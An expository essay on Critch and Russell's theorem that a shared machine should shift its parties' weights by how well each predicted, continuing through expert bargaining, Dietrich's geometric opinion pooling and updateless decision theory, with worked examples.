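Suppose that a white cake will arrive a week after the coloured one, and that both parties have always known it will be white. If the first cake is red, the weights are still 9:1 when the white cake comes, so Alice gets that too, even though she and Bob never disagreed about it. Both wanted this arrangement when they signed, because each was 90% sure of getting both cakes and so expected 54, against 47 from betting on the first and splitting the second.

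Suppose a coloured cake arrives every week, and Alice and Bob both regard the colours as independent. Then k red cakes in a row move the weights from 1:1 to 9ᵏ:1 in Alice's favour. After three, the ratio is 729:1, so Bob gets an indivisible object they both want only if it is worth more than 729 times as much to him as to Alice. A green cake divides the ratio by nine, so if the fourth cake is green, the ratio is still 81:1 and Alice gets that cake too.

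The optimal policy differs from a fresh bet every week, in which each cake goes to whoever predicted its colour. Over two weeks, separate bets are worth 54 to each party, while the optimal policy, which halves the second cake if its colour differs from the first, is worth 54.9. The advantage grows with time, because each party is almost certain that it will be ahead by the later weeks. Both parties therefore prefer the optimal policy to settling each bet and returning to equal weights.

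If Bob doesn't learn from the first three cakes, all of them red, he still thinks the next one is 90% likely to be green, and he expects his weight to match Alice's in about four weeks. Now consider the case where all the cakes come from one baker and both parties learn. After n cakes, of which m were red, Alice puts the chance of another red one at (9 + m)/(10 + n), and Bob puts it at (1 + m)/(10 + n). If 60% of the baker's cakes are red, both estimates approach 60%, but the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's approaches (0.6/0.4)⁸, or about 26:1, so Alice still gets every cake.

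Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, proved a general result of this kind for investors. If the investors know what kind of random process generates the data, and their priors allow for the true probabilities, then the likelihood ratio converges with probability one. Its limit depends on the density each prior assigned to the true probabilities, so an investor's wealth can reflect an early disagreement long after the disagreement has ended.

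Economists had studied these shifting weights for some years before 2017, in work that Critch and Russell do not discuss. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) asked whether markets favour traders with accurate beliefs. They showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and discount factors determine whether a consumer's share eventually shrinks to nothing. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through an example in which two people with logarithmic utility divide a fixed amount of goods in each period. Each person's share equals the probability that a Bayesian would give to that person's model, as the probability of heads does in Critch's proof.

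Under those preferences, a red cake would leave Alice with 90% of the goods and Bob with 10%. The shift is in the same direction in the original example, but Bob loses everything there because the robot has only three ways to divide the cake. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, neither person had the right model, and after 100 periods the one whose model was closer to the truth had 92% of the goods on average. If two different models are equally far from the truth, each person's share keeps swinging between nearly everything and nearly nothing.

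Critch and Russell's theorem covers cases that this example does not, including utilities that depend on the whole course of events and observations that depend on what the machine does. But QuantEcon states explicitly that the two people make all their trades before the first period and that a background enforcement procedure forces them to deliver, which matters just as much for Alice and Bob.

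### Staying with the original plan

The theorem also explains when a planner acting for both parties will be consistent over time. For a red cake, the original sum weights Alice's utility by w₁ × 0.9 and Bob's by w₂ × 0.1. A planner who keeps using those weights once the cake turns out to be red will follow the original plan, but one who goes back to w₁ and w₂ will be maximizing a different sum, and will halve the cake if w₁ and w₂ are equal.

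Shifting the weights also prevents the reversal over Clara and David's field. Once they know they have inherited it, the consistent weights are 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for Clara and ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 for David, so David still gets it.

A similar problem arises when people agree about probabilities but differ in patience. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) starts from a theorem by Jackson and Yariv. If a group's preferences respect unanimity and combine the utilities of members with different discount factors, they must either follow one member's preferences or be inconsistent over time. Letting the weights change over time removes the inconsistency. If Alice values next year's utility at 90% of this year's and Bob at 60%, a planner who wants to stick to the original plan must multiply the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5 every year.

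In Beker and Espino's model, the planner needs only the likelihood ratio, the current state and each investor's current beliefs to continue the plan, not the full history. The ratio is essential because a new manager who knew what Alice and Bob now believe, but not how well each had predicted, could not tell what the original plan required.

Hayashi asks why a group should feel bound by such a record. A court that enforces an old plan only because people once agreed to it would be a "slave" of the past, so Hayashi wants later judgments to have their own ethical basis. Hayashi's proposed test requires the principles behind the first judgment to hold for every later one, but lets the weights depend on what has happened or failed to happen. Shifting the weights by the likelihood ratio fits this test, since the planner still maximises a weighted sum at every stage. This does not answer the objection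 that a wrong prediction is a poor reason for Bob to go without cake.

The group could instead hold a single set of beliefs and update those. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that simply averaging the members' probabilities does not work. In his example, two gentlemen consider a duel and then learn that neither has a superior weapon. Averaging their new probabilities gives the duel an expected utility of −0.19 for the pair, but updating their old average gives 0.08. The group would therefore plan to fight if it learned this, then refuse once it did. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid such reversals only by averaging utilities in the ordinary way and combining probabilities geometrically, which means raising each to a power and multiplying the results.

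With equal powers, Alice and Bob's combined probability for a red cake would be 50%. The robot would plan to halve the cake and would keep to that plan, but Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27. A joint planner can thus stay consistent by changing the weights or by giving up bets that both parties want.

### What the theorem assumes about the parties

Even if the planner is consistent, the party that loses the bets may not be willing to uphold the contract. Critch and Russell hope that negotiations will be easier, provided the parties have "remained willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled." Their model has no stage at which a party could switch the machine off, obstruct it or change its instructions. If Bob could lock the kitchen door, his weight would have to rise after a red cake to keep him cooperating, but the theorem lowers it.

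Critch also lists problems that arise when the parties lack common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she has not, she should treat his opinion as evidence, and might accept a lower weight in exchange for what he knows. She might also lie about her beliefs. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and relies on what the parties report. If Alice claims to be only 50% sure of red, a red cake moves the weights to 5:1, and the robot still gives her all of it. A green cake moves them only to 5:9, so the robot splits it equally. By understating her confidence, she raises her expected utility from 27 to 29, while Bob's falls from 27 to 18.

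Critch considers the boundary between the machine and the world an even harder problem. The model treats them as separate, but someone could copy or simulate a real machine to predict or exploit it.

### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent to observe the shift. They used a version of FrozenLake, a standard computer test in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time, with two possible goals. The first party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and was certain that every move would work as intended. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so each move had a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

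The agent treated the parties' weights as its probabilities for the hidden coin. Desai and colleagues computed its policy by point-based value iteration, which finds good actions for a sample of possible probabilities and uses them to choose actions for the rest. They used a sample of 331, then ran the agent on each kind of ice.

When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move had probability 1 under the first party's model and 0.8 under the second's, so it multiplied the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1.25. After eight successes the ratio had grown about sixfold, and at the ninth frame the agent turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the agent's first move went wrong. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

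Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward a losing party would expect at each point on the two routes, since a party that expects little more from the agent may be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point, they ran 100 simulations under that party's own model and averaged the rewards. On the slippery ice, the first party's forecast collapsed after the first slip. On the other route, the second party's forecast stayed high until the agent turned at the ninth frame, then fell sharply.

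The second party became disappointed late because it expected a slip at any moment, and a single slip would have given it all the weight. A party that is losing weight may therefore stay content for a while and then suddenly have a reason to leave. The experiment does not test whether it would leave, because the parties were only models inside the program and could not stop the agent. Two runs on one small grid illustrate the theorem but provide little evidence of how often real parties would face such a moment.

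### Critch's later view of the result

In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Filan, Critch said that the theorem was not a recommendation and was partly a negative result. Critch's interest in Pareto optimality came from wanting people to cooperate, especially on powerful AI systems that nations or companies might otherwise fight over. Negotiators seldom know exactly how good the other side's alternatives are, so any avoidable waste in a joint plan makes it more likely that someone will find the plan worse than walking away.

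People may prefer a plan because they are mistaken. Critch gave the example of agreeing to record the podcast on software that later turned out to violate the guest's privacy. The guest would have lost a bet, and might never have agreed to take part if they had held accurate beliefs. An AI system that followed the theorem would settle a small bet at every step, and the weight it gives a party that predicts poorly "goes down and down and down." Critch described this as a conflict between cooperation and fairness, and did not claim to know how to balance them.

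Filan replied that stock markets also reward people who know more, yet most people seem to tolerate them. Critch pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests and worried that a few institutions with the means to predict well could come to control most resources. The comparison helps Critch's case more than Filan's in one respect, because an investor who knows little can buy a share of the whole market, as Filan noted, but a poor predictor has no equivalent way to avoid betting under the theorem.

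Critch wanted institutions that share an AI system to exchange information before settling on a policy, a step the 2018 model does not include. If Bob saw Alice's evidence and came to agree with her about the cake, they would have nothing left to bet on. He would still get half of a red cake, without relying on anyone's promise. Critch also doubted that people ever have common knowledge of a disagreement, because in Critch's experience a longer conversation always uncovers some misunderstanding or difference in information. If Critch is right, Aumann's theorem is a weaker description of real disputes, and one of the assumptions behind Critch's own theorem fails too.

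Critch thought the most plausible harm, though an unlikely one, was that someone would simply implement the formula. Everyone would sign willingly because the plan would look excellent by their own beliefs, and some would then lose nearly all their influence. By 2020 a few individual researchers were interested in the problem, but no group had taken it up.

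## 2021: The loss from bargaining after the evidence arrives

Keeping the bet on the cake helps the winner at the loser's expense. But some groups have nothing to divide, such as a medical panel whose members all want the same patients to recover and disagree only about which treatment will help. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo showed that such a group can do worse in every state of the world if it bargains after the evidence arrives instead of before.

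In the model, the experts share one utility function but have different priors over the possible states. They will see a public signal, such as the results of a trial, and they agree on how likely each signal is in each state. They must choose one treatment for everybody, and if they cannot agree, the status quo continues. If they can commit in advance, they use the Nash bargaining solution to choose a rule that assigns a treatment to each possible signal. If they cannot commit, they wait for the signal and then use the same solution to choose a single treatment based on their posteriors.

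If these experts had a common prior, they would agree about everything, and the timing effect that Myerson found among people with different utilities could not arise. Any loss therefore comes from the difference in their priors.

### Two doctors and three tests

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo illustrate the problem using what they call hard choices. Suppose Mona and Nils run a clinic during an epidemic caused by either a bacterium or a virus. They can prescribe an antibiotic, an antiviral or neither. The right drug adds 1 unit of utility and the wrong one subtracts 2, so a drug is worth prescribing only if the probability that it is the right one is above two-thirds. Mona is 80% sure of the bacterium and Nils is 80% sure of the virus. Mona therefore wants to prescribe the antibiotic now, Nils wants to prescribe the antiviral now, and each thinks the other's choice is worse than doing nothing. They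 are about to get the results of three independent tests, each right 70% of the time.

If they commit to a rule beforehand, the Nash solution gives their priors equal weight because their positions are symmetrical. They then prescribe as a single doctor who starts at 50:50 would. A probability of two-thirds means odds of 2 to 1, so they prescribe a drug whenever the likelihood ratio in favour of its cause exceeds 2. Two tests against one give a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so the clinic always follows the majority of the tests.

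If they bargain after seeing the test results, each can insist on the status quo. Nils starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the bacterium and accepts the antibiotic only if his odds pass 2 to 1, so he needs a likelihood ratio above 8. He will accept it if all three tests point to the bacterium, which gives a ratio of 12.7, but not if only two do.

| Tests pointing to the bacterium | Mona's posterior for it | Nils's posterior for it | Rule agreed beforehand | Bargain struck afterwards |
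|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 76% | Antibiotic | Antibiotic |
| 2 | 90% | 37% | Antibiotic | Neither |
| 1 | 63% | 10% | Antiviral | Neither |
| 0 | 24% | 2% | Antiviral | Antiviral |

If the cause is the bacterium, there is a 0.784 probability that most of the tests will point to it, so the committed rule yields an expected 0.784 − 2 × 0.216 = 0.352. Under later bargaining, the doctors prescribe the right drug with probability 0.343 and the wrong one with probability 0.027, which yields 0.343 − 2 × 0.027 = 0.289. Both figures are the same if the cause is the virus. The patients therefore do better on average under the commitment in either case, so anyone would expect them to do better under it, regardless of prior.

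Even so, the commitment can fail. If two of the three tests point to the bacterium, Nils still thinks the virus is more likely, and he expects the antibiotic to do the patients 0.89 units of harm. He therefore has a sincere reason to block it, unrelated to his own share.

Before the tests, Nils accepts this risk because he expects to be on the winning side more often. Under his prior, following the majority lowers the expected payoff by 0.214 when the tests split two to one for the bacterium and raises it by 0.277 when they split the other way, so he expects a net gain of 0.063. Mona's calculation is the same with the two splits reversed. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo therefore describe the rule as a bet in which each expert backs the signals that would support their own view.

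The bet on the cake lowers Alice and Bob's total utility whichever colour appears, but the doctors' bet raises the payoff in both states. The majority of three split tests is right 70% of the time, so acting on it is worth 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1. The doctors' bet passes the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues because both doctors would prefer it to bargaining later under any belief they shared. An outsider who would have stopped Alice and Bob from betting therefore has good reason to hold Mona and Nils to their rule.

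The size of the loss depends on the evidence, and without a commitment more evidence can make matters worse.

| Number of tests | Expected payoff with commitment | Expected payoff from bargaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.484 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.511 | 0.467 |

With three tests, the doctors can agree on a drug if all the results match. If a fourth test then contradicts the other three, the likelihood ratio falls to 5.4. That is still enough evidence under the committed rule, but one of the doctors will now refuse.

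As the number of tests grows, the committed payoff approaches 1, the value of always choosing the right drug. The payoff from later bargaining eventually does too, because enough evidence will persuade anyone who is not completely certain. If both doctors were certain from the start, no evidence would change their minds and the clinic would never prescribe anything. They would still gladly sign the committed rule, since each would be sure that the tests were likely to favour their side. When there is little evidence, strong disagreement can have the same effect as certainty. If Mona and Nils were each 90% sure, they would need a likelihood ratio of 18, which three tests could never provide.

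### Whose belief the bargain follows

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo explain the loss by describing a "Nash planner", an imaginary decision maker who would choose the same treatment as the bargainers. Let Gᵢ be the gain over the status quo that expert i expects from the bargain. Maximising the product of these gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. A small change that raises expert i's expected gain by d adds d/Gᵢ to that sum, so it counts for more if the expert expected little to begin with. The bargain therefore maximises expected utility under a weighted average of the experts' probabilities,

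π(θ) = Σᵢ mᵢ × pᵢ(θ), with mᵢ proportional to 1/Gᵢ.

Here pᵢ(θ) is the probability that expert i gives to state θ, and the weights mᵢ add up to 1. The most pessimistic expert has the greatest weight.

When the experts commit beforehand, the planner forms this average from their priors and then updates it by Bayes' rule. After signal s, the ratio of two experts' weights becomes

mᵢ(s)/mⱼ(s) = (pᵢ(s)/pⱼ(s)) × (mᵢ/mⱼ),

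where pᵢ(s) is the probability that expert i had given to the signal. This is the same shift by the likelihood ratio as in Critch and Russell's theorem, except that it applies to the experts' beliefs, because their utilities are the same.

When the experts bargain after the signal arrives, the planner has to form a new average from their posteriors. The weights depend only on how much each expert now expects to gain, and no longer on how well each predicted the signal.

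Suppose all three tests point to the bacterium. Mona had given this result a 28% probability and Nils 9%, so the committed planner gives Mona 76% of the weight and puts the probability of the bacterium at 93%. If they bargain after seeing the results, Mona expects the antibiotic to gain 0.94 and Nils only 0.28. That gives Nils 77% of the weight, and the resulting planner puts the probability at only 81%. Both planners would prescribe the antibiotic, but with a finer range of treatments to choose from, their different beliefs would lead them to different ones.

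A bargain may also mix treatments. Suppose the right drug gained 2 and the wrong one lost only 1. Without tests, Mona and Nils would give each drug to half of the patients, for an average gain of 0.5 whatever the cause. A single doctor would do this only if exactly indifferent between the drugs. Mona and Nils would still mix them if their priors changed a little, though in slightly different proportions.

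### Why the later bargain is worse in every state

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo proved in general that when experts bargain after the evidence arrives, their choices react too little to it and their overall rule is inadmissible. This means that some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

To see both effects, suppose Mona and Nils can vary the doses of the two drugs. Each combination of doses gives a gain of x if the cause is the bacterium and y if it is the virus, and they can choose any x and y with x² + y² ≤ 1. They will see the result of one test, which is right 75% of the time, so each result has a likelihood ratio of 3.

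| | Gain if the test is right | Gain if the test is wrong | Expected gain, whatever the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule agreed beforehand | 0.949 | 0.316 | 0.791 |
| Bargain struck afterwards | 0.875 | 0.484 | 0.777 |

After a test that points to the bacterium, the committed planner puts the bacterium's probability at 75%, while the later bargain corresponds to a probability of only 64%. The later bargain hedges more, and so under-reacts to the test, because the doctor whom the test has contradicted has more influence than before. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo proved that, in general, the likelihood ratio has a cut-off value. Above it, the committed rule gains more than the later bargain does in the state that the evidence supports, and below it the committed rule gains more in the other state.

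The same example shows why the later bargain is inadmissible. A doctor with a single prior would choose x and y so that x/y equalled the odds on the bacterium. The test multiplies these odds by 3 if it points to the bacterium and by 1/3 if it points to the virus, so the doctor's values of x/y after the two results would differ by a factor of 9. The committed rule meets this condition, with values of 3 and 1/3. Later bargaining gives 1.81 and 1/1.81, which differ by a factor of only 3.3, so no single prior could lead to both choices.

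The proof then uses the Complete Class Theorem, a standard result in statistics. Under that theorem, every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some prior. A rule that fits no prior must therefore be inadmissible. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo show that this happens whenever four conditions hold:

- At least two experts have different priors.
- The signals carry some information about the state.
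- The set of achievable gains is strictly convex and has a smooth boundary, as the circle does.
- There are only two states.

The smooth boundary matters because each change in the planner's belief then changes the treatment. If the boundary has corners, a planner with the wrong belief may still choose the right treatment. The original choice between two drugs and nothing has corners, so the theorem does not cover it, and the loss depends on the numbers. For example, if a single test were 95% accurate (a likelihood ratio of 19), Mona and Nils would prescribe the same drug whether they bargained before or after the test, and would lose nothing.

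The proof relies on ranking all signals by how strongly they support one state over the other, which is possible when there are two states. For more than two states, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo have a weaker result. It covers two experts and requires that the set of choices be smooth and strictly convex, and that the experts' posteriors still differ after every signal. If their priors differ enough about which signals will appear, the bargain they reach after seeing the signal is not ex ante Pareto optimal. Both experts would prefer some other rule by their own priors, but that rule need not be better in every state.

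The measure of disagreement is p₁(s)/p₂(s), the ratio of the probabilities that the two experts gave to a signal. The relevant quantity is how much this ratio varies across signals. Any variation is enough if one expert has less than half of the planner's weight after some signal and more than half after another. Mona and Nils meet this condition because the test result determines which is the pessimist.

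The proof constructs a trade that shifts the doses slightly towards what Mona wants if the test points to the bacterium, and towards what Nils wants if it points the other way. Mona thinks the first result is 65% likely and Nils thinks the second is, so each gains after the result they consider more likely and gives something up after the other. The trade requires no money, which matters because all the patients get the same treatment and neither doctor has anything else to offer. The doctors need this kind of bet to make good use of the evidence, although economists usually treat bets between people with different beliefs as wasteful.

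These results assume that everyone has a veto and that groups settle their differences according to Nash's solution. A clinic with a chief doctor who started at 50:50 would follow the majority of the tests without any advance agreement. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo suspect that their results also hold when the experts have different utilities, but their proofs rely on the planner's single average belief, which exists only when the utilities are the same.

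### Merging the priors

Mona and Nils could also avoid the problem by agreeing on one prior for the clinic. If they settle on 50% and update it by Bayes' rule, they will follow the majority of the tests, as they would under the committed rule. But many groups ask for their members' opinions only when they have to decide, so they need a way of pooling opinions that gives the same answer whether they pool before or after updating on new evidence.

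Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Geometric pooling multiplies powers of them instead, where the powers add up to 1, and rescales the results into probabilities. For two people with equal powers and two states, the pooled odds are

√(o₁ × o₂),

where o₁ and o₂ are the two people's odds.

Suppose that before Alice and Bob see the cake, the baker's assistant, who is right 75% of the time, says it is red. This report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so Alice's odds on red rise from 9 to 27, a probability of 96.4%, and Bob's rise from 1/9 to 1/3, a probability of 25%.

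| Method | Pool the priors, then update | Update, then pool the posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.607 |
| Geometric, equal powers | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Geometric pooling gives the same answer both times because the evidence multiplies both people's odds by 3, which also multiplies the geometric mean of their odds by 3. Linear pooling of the posteriors falls short because it ignores how well each person predicted the assistant's report. Alice gave it a probability of 70% and Bob gave it 30%. If their weights moved to 0.7 and 0.3, the average of their posteriors would be 0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

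The shortfall can lower the expected payoff as much as late bargaining does. If two of the three tests at the clinic point to the bacterium, the average of Mona's and Nils's posteriors is 64%, just under the two-thirds they need to prescribe the antibiotic. So a clinic that averages posteriors will prescribe it only when all three tests point to the bacterium, and its expected payoff will again be 0.289. The geometric pool of the same posteriors is 70%, so a clinic that used it would prescribe the antibiotic after two such tests, and its expected payoff would be 0.352.

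### Dietrich's theorem

The duel that Dietrich describes, in which a pair's preferences reverse after averaging, is an example of the same failure. Dietrich's theorem identifies all the ways of avoiding it. A rule takes the current preferences of every member and produces preferences for the group. The group's preferences must maximise expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities, and the rule must satisfy three further conditions:

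- **Dynamic rationality:** when everybody learns that an event has happened, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- **Minimal Pareto:** if all members assign the same probabilities to everything, and all are indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the members' preferences never cause a jump in the group's.

If the members' utilities are fixed and there are at least three states, only one family of rules meets these conditions. In this family, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a geometric pool of the members' probabilities. A slightly stronger Pareto condition guarantees that no member's utility has a negative weight. The weights and the exponents in the pool may depend on the members' utilities but not on their beliefs, so no member loses influence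 by predicting badly.

Updating never changes utilities, so the group's utility function cannot depend on what its members believe. It must be the same as if they all shared a prior, and in that case Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

For the probabilities, take any two states. If the group learns that one of them must be true, only their relative probability matters. The group's ratio for these states can therefore depend only on the members' ratios for the same two states. Call this function f, and let x be the list of the members' ratios for states 1 and 2, and y the list for states 2 and 3. Multiplying the two lists term by term gives the ratios for states 1 and 3, so

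f(xy) = f(x) × f(y).

The only continuous functions with this property raise each member's ratio to a power and multiply the results. The powers must add up to 1, or the group would reject a prior that all its members shared. This argument requires at least three states, and Dietrich notes that the theorem fails with exactly two. The example with the baker's assistant has four, because each state specifies both the colour of the cake and what the assistant says.

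### Which unanimous preferences the group may overrule

The usual Pareto condition requires the group to follow any preference that all its members share, whatever their reasons. Dietrich replaces it with the minimal version, which applies only when the members agree about the probability of every event, so the group may reject Alice and Bob's bet.

In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed an intermediate condition. It requires the group to respect a unanimous preference if the members agree on the probabilities of the events that affect the two options, even if they disagree about other things. They showed that a group that meets this condition and maximises expected utility must pool probabilities linearly.

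Dietrich objects that people can agree about an event for conflicting reasons. Some Britons might think that leaving the European Union would harm the economy because they believe government advisers said so and were right. Others might think so because they believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. Both groups give economic harm the same probability, but they base it on conflicting beliefs about what the advisers said.

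The minimal condition also lets the group overrule agreements that seem perfectly sound. Suppose the cake might also be blue. Alice gives red 80%, green 10% and blue 10%, and Bob swaps the figures for red and green. With equal powers, the geometric pool gives blue

0.1/(√0.08 + √0.08 + 0.1) = 15%.

The group would pay $12 for a ticket worth $100 if the cake is blue, although Alice and Bob both value it at $10. Linear pooling would keep the group's probability of blue at 10%.

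Geometric pooling also depends on how finely people describe the world. In the case where the cake must be red or green, Alice and Bob might distinguish two shades of green. Alice gives light green 9% and dark green 1%, while Bob gives them 9% and 81%. Neither has changed their mind about red, but its pooled probability rises from 50% to 62.5%. Linear pooling again avoids this. Dietrich replies that people who start to notice finer distinctions usually revise their old probabilities as well, so in practice linear pools would change too.

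### Should the order matter?

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, rejects Dietrich's requirement that updating and pooling give the same result in either order. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while another is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, the first becomes certain that it is mild, and the second remains certain that it is severe. Someone who knew only these posteriors might trust both equally, but someone who had also seen the priors would trust the first expert less, because that expert had thought any outbreak unlikely.

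Dietrich's theorem excludes this exact case because there is no state that both experts consider possible. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the geometric formula gives zero divided by zero in such cases. But Yang's point would still hold if the experts gave small probabilities to the states they had ruled out.

Yang proposes requiring that the order not matter only in cases where the experts had agreed on the probability of every state that the evidence excludes. In those cases, the evidence does not show who is the better predictor. Together with two unanimity conditions and a standard axiom of expected utility, this weaker requirement leads to linear pooling with fixed weights. Yang also proves that if the order must never matter, the same unanimity conditions force the group to copy a single expert. Under one of those conditions, the group must prefer one option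 to another if every expert expects more from it. Geometric pooling violates this condition, as the ticket on the blue cake shows, so the result does not apply to it.

The dispute is partly about whether the group can use a record of its members' priors. If it can, it can pool them linearly once and then apply Bayes' rule, which shifts the weights towards whoever predicted better. The Nash planner for the committed rule does this. The group is then consistent over time, and bad predictors lose influence, as Yang wants. Dietrich's rule can use only the members' current preferences. Without a record of priors, a group that pools linearly will sometimes contradict its own plans, and Dietrich warns that people could then manipulate its decisions by delaying the release of information.

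Elkin and Pettigrew stress in *Opinion Pooling* that no pooling rule is best for every purpose, and that applies to both methods here. If two people start at 50:50 and both reach 75% after seeing the same test, geometric pooling correctly leaves the group at 75%. If they each reach 75% after a different, independent test, the group should multiply their odds and reach 90%. A difference in priors involves no hidden evidence of this kind, so the group has no correct figure to recover.

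### What a merged prior costs

If Alice and Bob merge their priors with equal weights and powers, they return to the equal split. Neither has a lost bet to reopen, but each gives up the gain of 7 that the bet offered.

Choosing different powers would not restore the bet. Alice and Bob do not care about the colour for its own sake, so once they can see the cake, the group's prior does not affect how the group ranks the possible divisions.

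For Mona and Nils, a merged prior of 50:50 does as well as the committed rule, because both lead to the same prescriptions. But it does not remove the need for commitment. After two test results that favor the bacterium and one that favors the virus, the clinic's official probability for the bacterium is 70%, but Nils's own is only 37%. He will want to stop the antibiotic unless something binds him to the clinic's belief or he has adopted it as his own.

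## 2009–2024: Updateless parties and the choice of a prior

In the cases so far, a court, a deposit or the prospect of later deals has kept the losing party to a deal. Since 2009, some decision theorists have studied agents that would keep to it for another reason. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose a whole policy and follows that policy whatever it later observes, so it never re-ranks its options using what it has since learned.

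The idea grew out of a thought experiment, *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), posted on the online forum LessWrong. Omega, who is honest and predicts people's choices perfectly, tells Petra that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. Petra knew nothing about the game until after the toss, so she could not have committed in advance to paying.

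Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. According to LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory*, she should then refuse under both of the most common decision theories, although under both it would have been worthwhile to agree beforehand.

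*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposes a theory under which Petra pays. It treats an agent as a program that takes everything the agent remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. The agent finds every place in the possible worlds it cares about where the program, or anything that computes the same answer, receives that input. It then chooses the output with the highest expected utility over all those worlds. Here, those places are Petra in the tails world and Omega's prediction of her in the heads world. The output "pay" costs $100 in the tails world and earns $10,000 in the heads world. Each world still counts for half, because no step in the calculation sets the probability of heads to zero.

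McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a revised version in which the agent chooses its policy before looking at any input. A policy f gives an output for every possible input, and its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible course of events E. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy once and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it receives.

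Updateless agents still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, a program predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white balls, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the right colour. After one red ball, the best policy gives red a probability of 4/9, as Bayes' rule would. The prediction made after a red ball affects the score only in cases where a red ball came first, so the other cases have no bearing on which prediction is best. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, what Petra does after tails also affects what she gets after heads.

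### Why Bob hands over a red cake

Bob has signed the bet on the colour of the cake, and the cake is red. He can lock the kitchen door and force an equal split worth 20. If he updates on the colour, he compares 20 with nothing and locks the door. If he is updateless, he compares policies by his prior, which still gives a red cake a probability of 10%. The value of each policy depends on whether Alice can tell beforehand which one he follows.

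| Bob's policy | Bob expects if Alice can tell | Bob expects if Alice cannot tell and trusts him |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a red cake | 27 | 27 |
| Lock the door on a red cake | 20 | 29 |

If Alice knows that Bob would lock the door, she will agree only to an equal split. If she mistakenly trusts him, he gets all of a green cake and half of a red one, which is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 to him. Honoring the bet is worth only 27 to him, so being updateless does not by itself make Bob honest. He hands over the red cake because Alice would not have offered the bet to someone who would lock the door.

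Alice doesn't have to detect every would-be cheat. If she recognises one with probability q and never suspects an honest Bob, a policy of locking the door is worth 29 − 9q to Bob, so he does better by being honest whenever q is above 2/9. Bob also needs assurance that Alice will keep her side of the bet. If she would lock the door when the cake is green, he expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18 from keeping his side, which is less than he would get from an equal split.

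*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) treats it as a big assumption that agents can act updatelessly and make this credible to others. Computer programs might manage this by reading each other's code. But DiGiovanni points out that an agent who follows ordinary causal decision theory could also commit itself to such a policy in advance. Being updateless therefore makes a difference to Bob only if he had no chance to show Alice a binding commitment before the cake arrived.

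Bob's choice also depends on when he becomes updateless. If he does so only after seeing the red cake, and takes his beliefs at that moment as his prior, he assigns red a probability of 100% and locks the door. He could also have stopped updating too early. If he once thought red and green equally likely, and still used that prior after becoming 90% sure of green, he would have preferred an equal split to the bet. In July 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raised a similar question about where the probabilities of one-half in Petra's calculation came from.

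### A deal that nobody signed

An updateless agent that keeps the deals it would have made may owe something under a deal it never made. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) describes one machine that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi and given one of them control of the universe.

| Millionth digit of pi | Machine in control | What the universe can produce |
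|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip machine | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | Staple machine | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

The digit is odd. The staple machine asks for control because, before either machine knew the digit, both would have agreed that the winner should hand over the universe. That agreement would have given the paperclip machine an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of 10¹⁰.

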